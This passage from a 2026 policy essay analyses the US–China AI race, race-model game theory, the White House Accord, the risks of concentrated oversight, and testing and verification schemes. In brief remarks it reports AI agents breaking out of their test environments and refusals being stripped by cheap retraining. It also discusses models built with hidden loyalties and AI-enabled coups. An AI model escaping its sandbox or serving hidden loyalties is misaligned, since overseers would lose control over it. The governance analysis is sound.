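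The sandbox gives the developer more control than restricted downloads, because the developer can close it. Restricted downloads depend on every recipient keeping the file safe, and one leak would make the model public. Staged access also helps only if defenders use the extra time well. Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months of June, but by October defenders had released far fewer patches than they had found flaws.

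Özcan and colleagues would scale rules to capability, leaving most models open and demanding stronger evidence of safety as a model becomes more dangerous. A translation model would face lighter rules than a hacking tool, but the approach requires developers to use the same tests. In 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with biological or similar weapons. DeepSeek had meanwhile published a version of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. R1 may have been worse at the dangerous tasks, but without a common test, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic was too cautious or DeepSeek too careless.

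Training compute is easier to measure than danger, but a compute threshold can miss important changes to a model. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Retraining Kimi K3 on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of that threshold, and might be enough to remove its refusals. A rule based on compute can require the original developer to test a model before release, but it won't cover someone who later removes the safeguards this way.

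**Checks built into chips.** Gomes wants supervision to move from the model to the hardware. Future chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most powerful models to approved machines and regularly report their compliance with the rules. Chips already in use would lack these features for years, and most current systems for secure computing run on ordinary processors, which are on average about a twelfth as fast as graphics chips for this work. A frontier model tied to approved chips would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, because people couldn't run their copies wherever they liked.

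## How the rivalry changes state oversight

Rivalry with China has made the US government reluctant to regulate AI companies by law, but it has also led officials to become more involved with the companies' strongest models. China's government has become more involved with its developers too. Officials in both countries now have more influence over who gets powerful AI than they had a year ago, and outsiders have few ways to check how they use that influence.

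### The race model

The best-known argument that competition erodes safety comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They imagine several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, a system that would give its builder an enormous advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their work, describes the race as a static game, in which each team makes one choice and can't revise it. The assumptions are:

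- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's system is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets nothing.
- A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else. The "enmity" e is 0 if a team doesn't mind losing and 1 if it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

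Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore overtakes if s is more than Δ/e, so the leader can't afford to be safer than

s = Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With enmity at 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 or more could choose full safety.

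Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it tends to shrink the leader's lead. More surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities can also increase the danger. With two teams and μ no greater than e, average safety is μ/(2e) if neither team knows either's capability, and μ/(3e) if both teams know both capabilities. With μ at 0.6 and e at 0.8, the chance of disaster is 62.5% without the information and 75% with it.

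Later models differ on whether fear of disaster can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that players race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would hit both sides whoever caused it and so doesn't affect the choice between moving now and waiting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which low risk sustains perpetual racing but high risk rules it out. The difference seems to depend on whether a player expects its own restraint to make the world safer, which it won't if a rival is about to cause the same disaster anyway.

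Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace. The 2016 result seems to contradict this because it comes from a model of a race that happens once, where knowing that a rival is close can make a team careless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rivals deal with each other repeatedly, so each needs to see whether the other is keeping its side of a bargain.

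Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* to treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. They argue that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers think, and that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race.

### Do governments and companies behave this way?

President Trump often cites the race with China as a reason to leave AI companies alone. Before Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred name for AI, short for "super intelligence" (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).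 But he also said he would oppose regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", so he might have resisted regulation even without a Chinese competitor.

Anthropic's change of policy in February resembles the race model more closely. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model's terms, Anthropic would be careful only when Δ was large. But the competitor could be American, and OpenAI was a closer rival than any Chinese developer. The change is therefore better evidence of a race between companies than of one between countries.

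Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's. By 2026 estimates, that lead was between two and eight months.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to start regulating the pace of AI, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. In the race model, the leader can take full safety precautions once its lead reaches a definite size, but American politicians have not said what size that is, so they can always ask for a larger lead.

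Companies sometimes stop despite the competition. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work and acknowledged that this hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The pause followed incidents in which its agents broke out of their test environments. A company would have had less reason to stop if it expected a rival to cause the same disaster anyway.

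A lead can also make a government more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him "more leeway" to approve discussions with China (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The country behind may take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were losing a simulated race, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. If states behave like this, chip controls that widen the American lead could make American developers more careful and Chinese ones less so. However, a simplified game is weak evidence of how governments would behave.

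### Testing, the Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The same rivalry gives governments a reason to supervise models more closely, as assets to protect. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to set up voluntary government checks of frontier models before their public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) links the order to fears about the models' hacking abilities. The programme later exempted open-weight models, including Chinese ones, so the government looks most closely at hosted American models.

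On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemical threats, and stop it from breaking into other systems
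- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test and still keep its promise. The Accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

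The Accord does not cover who may use a model or whether a developer may publish the weights, so it has no direct effect on public access. Some important developers, including Amazon, did not sign it.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It will consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about the start of February 2027). Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. The Force must assess AI's risks while pursuing its stated aim of keeping America ahead in AI.

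Other plans would give the government more control over access. Officials are considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). If he acts on this, customers in Brazil or Indonesia could lose the simplest way around November's chip rule, which is to rent from an American company's local data centre.

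China's government has gained influence through a different procedure, which now requires developers to register exports of listed AI technologies. Both governments would probably want some control over powerful hacking tools even without a rival. The rivalry better explains why their rules so often depend on a user's nationality or a model's country of origin, neither of which shows how dangerous the model is.

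### What can go wrong with a few overseers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the most extreme abuse in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. If AI systems could do most of that work, this protection would weaken. The paper describes three dangers:

- Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the law.
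- Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear trustworthy, and other institutions might then adopt them.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy.

The danger from exclusive access applies most directly to gated models. Restricting access to keep a model from criminals also gives the people who approve its users an advantage over everyone else, including courts, journalists and opposition parties. The paper is about future systems, and none of the access programmes of 2026 comes close to letting a group take over a country. But emergency arrangements can last, and governments are now deciding who gets a say in approving users.

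Ordinary favouritism is a more immediate risk. An official who can delay a model or approve its users could reward friendly companies or punish critics. Some people suspected this when the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. There may have been a good security reason, but outsiders couldn't judge because they couldn't read the letter.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes proper public debate about the risks harder. Rivalry can therefore give officials more power over AI while making it easier for them to withhold their reasons for using that power.

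The six large companies in the Accord could also capture oversight, because they will meet to set the standards themselves. They might choose requirements that they can meet easily and smaller competitors can't. OpenAI has since proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before passing a series of capability thresholds. It wants the first threshold to give priority to "monitorability", because it gets harder to follow what a model is doing as the model becomes more capable. If regulators took this to mean that developers must be able to watch their models in use, no open-weight model could meet the requirement.

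When there are few overseers, one mistake can also affect users everywhere at once. If every developer relied on one test that missed a dangerous skill, every model with that skill would pass. A mistaken restriction would spread in the same way, since a single letter can remove a hosted model from all its users.

Countries that depend on foreign models are particularly exposed. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman showed in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that a state that controls a central point in a network, such as the international payments system, can watch what passes through it or cut others off. A government could do both through the companies that host its country's models.

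The US government worries about the reverse of this dependence. Its Pax Silica initiative, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, aims to reduce "coercive dependencies", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). On 15 November, the State Department announced that nine partners, including Singapore, had signed a declaration under the initiative. A day later, the Commerce Department nonetheless filed the rule that added Singapore to the countries needing licences for advanced chips.

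### Wide access can spread dangerous power too

Publishing the weights of every powerful model would prevent exclusive access, but it would also give the same abilities to people no institution restrains. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre on international security, warns that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. It adds that neither China nor the United States would benefit.

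Open weights also do less to balance a government's power than they seem to. Opponents would get the same model, but the government has an army, a police force and far more computing power, so it could use the model on a larger scale. Someone plotting a coup could also retrain a published model to ignore the law. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing the most sensitive capabilities among several independent institutions rather than with everyone.

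According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that in race models, splitting an industry into more firms moves its resources from safety towards speed. OpenAI argues that competition keeps power from concentrating in one organisation, though it has an interest in this argument because it has strong competitors and wants to avoid being broken up or nationalised. Both effects could be real, in which case having more developers would reduce the danger of concentrated power but increase the danger of neglected safety. Adding independent overseers is a more promising way to limit power because it doesn't add another developer to the race.

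### Checks on the overseers

An audit is more independent if the company doesn't choose or pay the auditor, and more useful if the findings reach somebody who can act on them. The Accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The committee can demand repairs, but the government and the public may not learn about a failure. A law could require companies to publish a summary and give the full report to a regulator.

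Courts can overturn unlawful orders, and in March one blocked parts of the administration's action against Anthropic. But they are less useful against brief, secret restrictions. The government lifted the June order within 18 days, before a court was likely to reach a final decision, and foreign customers would have struggled to challenge a letter they hadn't seen. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so a developer there has little chance of winning a national security case against a ministry.

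Published rules let companies see what officials will count as dangerous and let others notice when officials treat similar models differently. China's draft export controls compare well with the American order of June in this respect, because they have numerical thresholds and a public comment period. However, the draft's vaguer parts would still leave officials plenty of discretion. Good rules would also set a deadline for each decision, require written reasons and allow an appeal.

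Several licensing bodies could limit both error and abuse, depending on how they share the decision. Suppose that each of three bodies wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Harmless models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
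| Two of the three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Approval from any one is enough | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from two of the three bodies reduces both kinds of error. An official who wants to block a critic's model must also win over a second body. These benefits largely disappear if the bodies use the same tests or answer to the same minister. Competition between countries is a poor substitute, because a developer refused permission in one country might release its model in the other. One approval would then be enough, as in the last row of the table.

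### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The delegations were badly matched because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

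*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments put the arrangement in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical texts, which establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and promise a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both points.

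The American and Chinese texts differ in small ways. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while China expected it "in" November. The White House used the term "super intelligence" and claimed both leaders had agreed to it, while China used "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

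Neither text makes clear what the channel is for. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel's purpose matters if, for example, agents from an American company break into a Chinese power network during a test. Beijing might take this for an attack unless Washington could explain quickly and convincingly that nobody had ordered it. The channel was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA, which cited Reuters.

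Officials have described more than the governments have written down:

| Occasion | In both governments' texts | In officials' remarks or one government's text |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested discussing runaway agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons |
| New York, 10 November | Nothing new | Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release |
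| Shenzhen, 19 November, and the days after | No joint text on AI | Xi called for closer coordination and human control; Trump announced "joint guardrails"; Bessent described an understanding on military AI |

Bessent's list of topics comes from Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, and his November speech comes from The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

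China's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes one sentence about AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account doesn't mention guardrails, the incident channel, testing or military limits.

According to KJZZ, Trump announced guardrails the next day without giving details, although he had previously said regulation would help China win the race. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. That would go further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge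 of military AI*).

The two governments also disagree about where talks should lead. White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", while China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Bessent's statement in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead" supports this reading.

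By early December, the two governments had announced no further agreement on AI. Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency there. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to secure a safety pact, which would need American and Chinese consent, at a summit in Manchester in November 2027 (Politico, carried by the Greek outlet Enikos). Robert Trager (2026), an Oxford specialist in AI governance, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December that a binding treaty on the pace of AI was unlikely for now. He proposed an international standards body modelled on those in global finance.

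### Could rivals agree on tests without limiting access?

Foreign evaluators could most easily test models that developers are about to make public anyway. Brookings lists open-source models and China's access to American models among the questions the US–China dialogue has yet to settle. One possible answer is to use the week or two in which Moonshot typically sells a model before publishing its weights. Foreign evaluators could test the model for a few dangerous skills through its API during that time, without receiving the weights or delaying the release.

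The agreement could keep testing from becoming a licensing system by letting the developer publish on schedule unless the model exceeded a danger threshold that both governments had announced in advance. A model above the threshold would stay hosted until the developer had dealt with the problem. This would limit access in some cases, but testing is of little use if the results can't affect release. Most models would face only a short check.

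The threshold would have to be based on specific skills. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to compare models' general ability. Perplexity could help identify models that deserve close attention, but it can't show whether a model can break into a power network or design a pathogen.

A developer might cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it plans to release. With an open-weight model, testers can detect this. The developer would give them a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. Once the weights were public, anyone could compute the published file's fingerprint and compare the two. The testers would also need to repeat some tests on that file, since they had only used the hosted version before. By then nobody could recall the model, but a developer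 caught cheating could lose the right to a quick test next time.

Hosted models are easier to correct but harder to verify, because a provider can change its model after the test or treat testers differently from ordinary customers. Evaluators could run unannounced tests through ordinary accounts, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't serve China, and neither company is likely to give Chinese officials a model without safeguards. Each country could instead test its own hosted models with an agreed method and share the results. Both could start by testing a public model, such as Kimi K3 or Amazon's Ergo, and comparing scores to see whether they measure the same things.

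Secret models are the hardest to oversee, because tests of public models can't show that an army isn't training a stronger one in private. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact doesn't require trust, but that each side will hold back only if it is confident that the other is constrained too.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to look for such training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the developer's training records. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and secretly uses 750 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors sample 50 chips, the chance that they find at least one of the 750 is

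1 − (1 − 0.075)⁵⁰ ≈ 98%

The method works only in data centres that inspectors know about and with chips whose records they can trust. Existing chips don't keep such records, and neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors in. An agreement on testing public releases could start without trusted records or inspections, but it would not cover the military systems that each side fears most.
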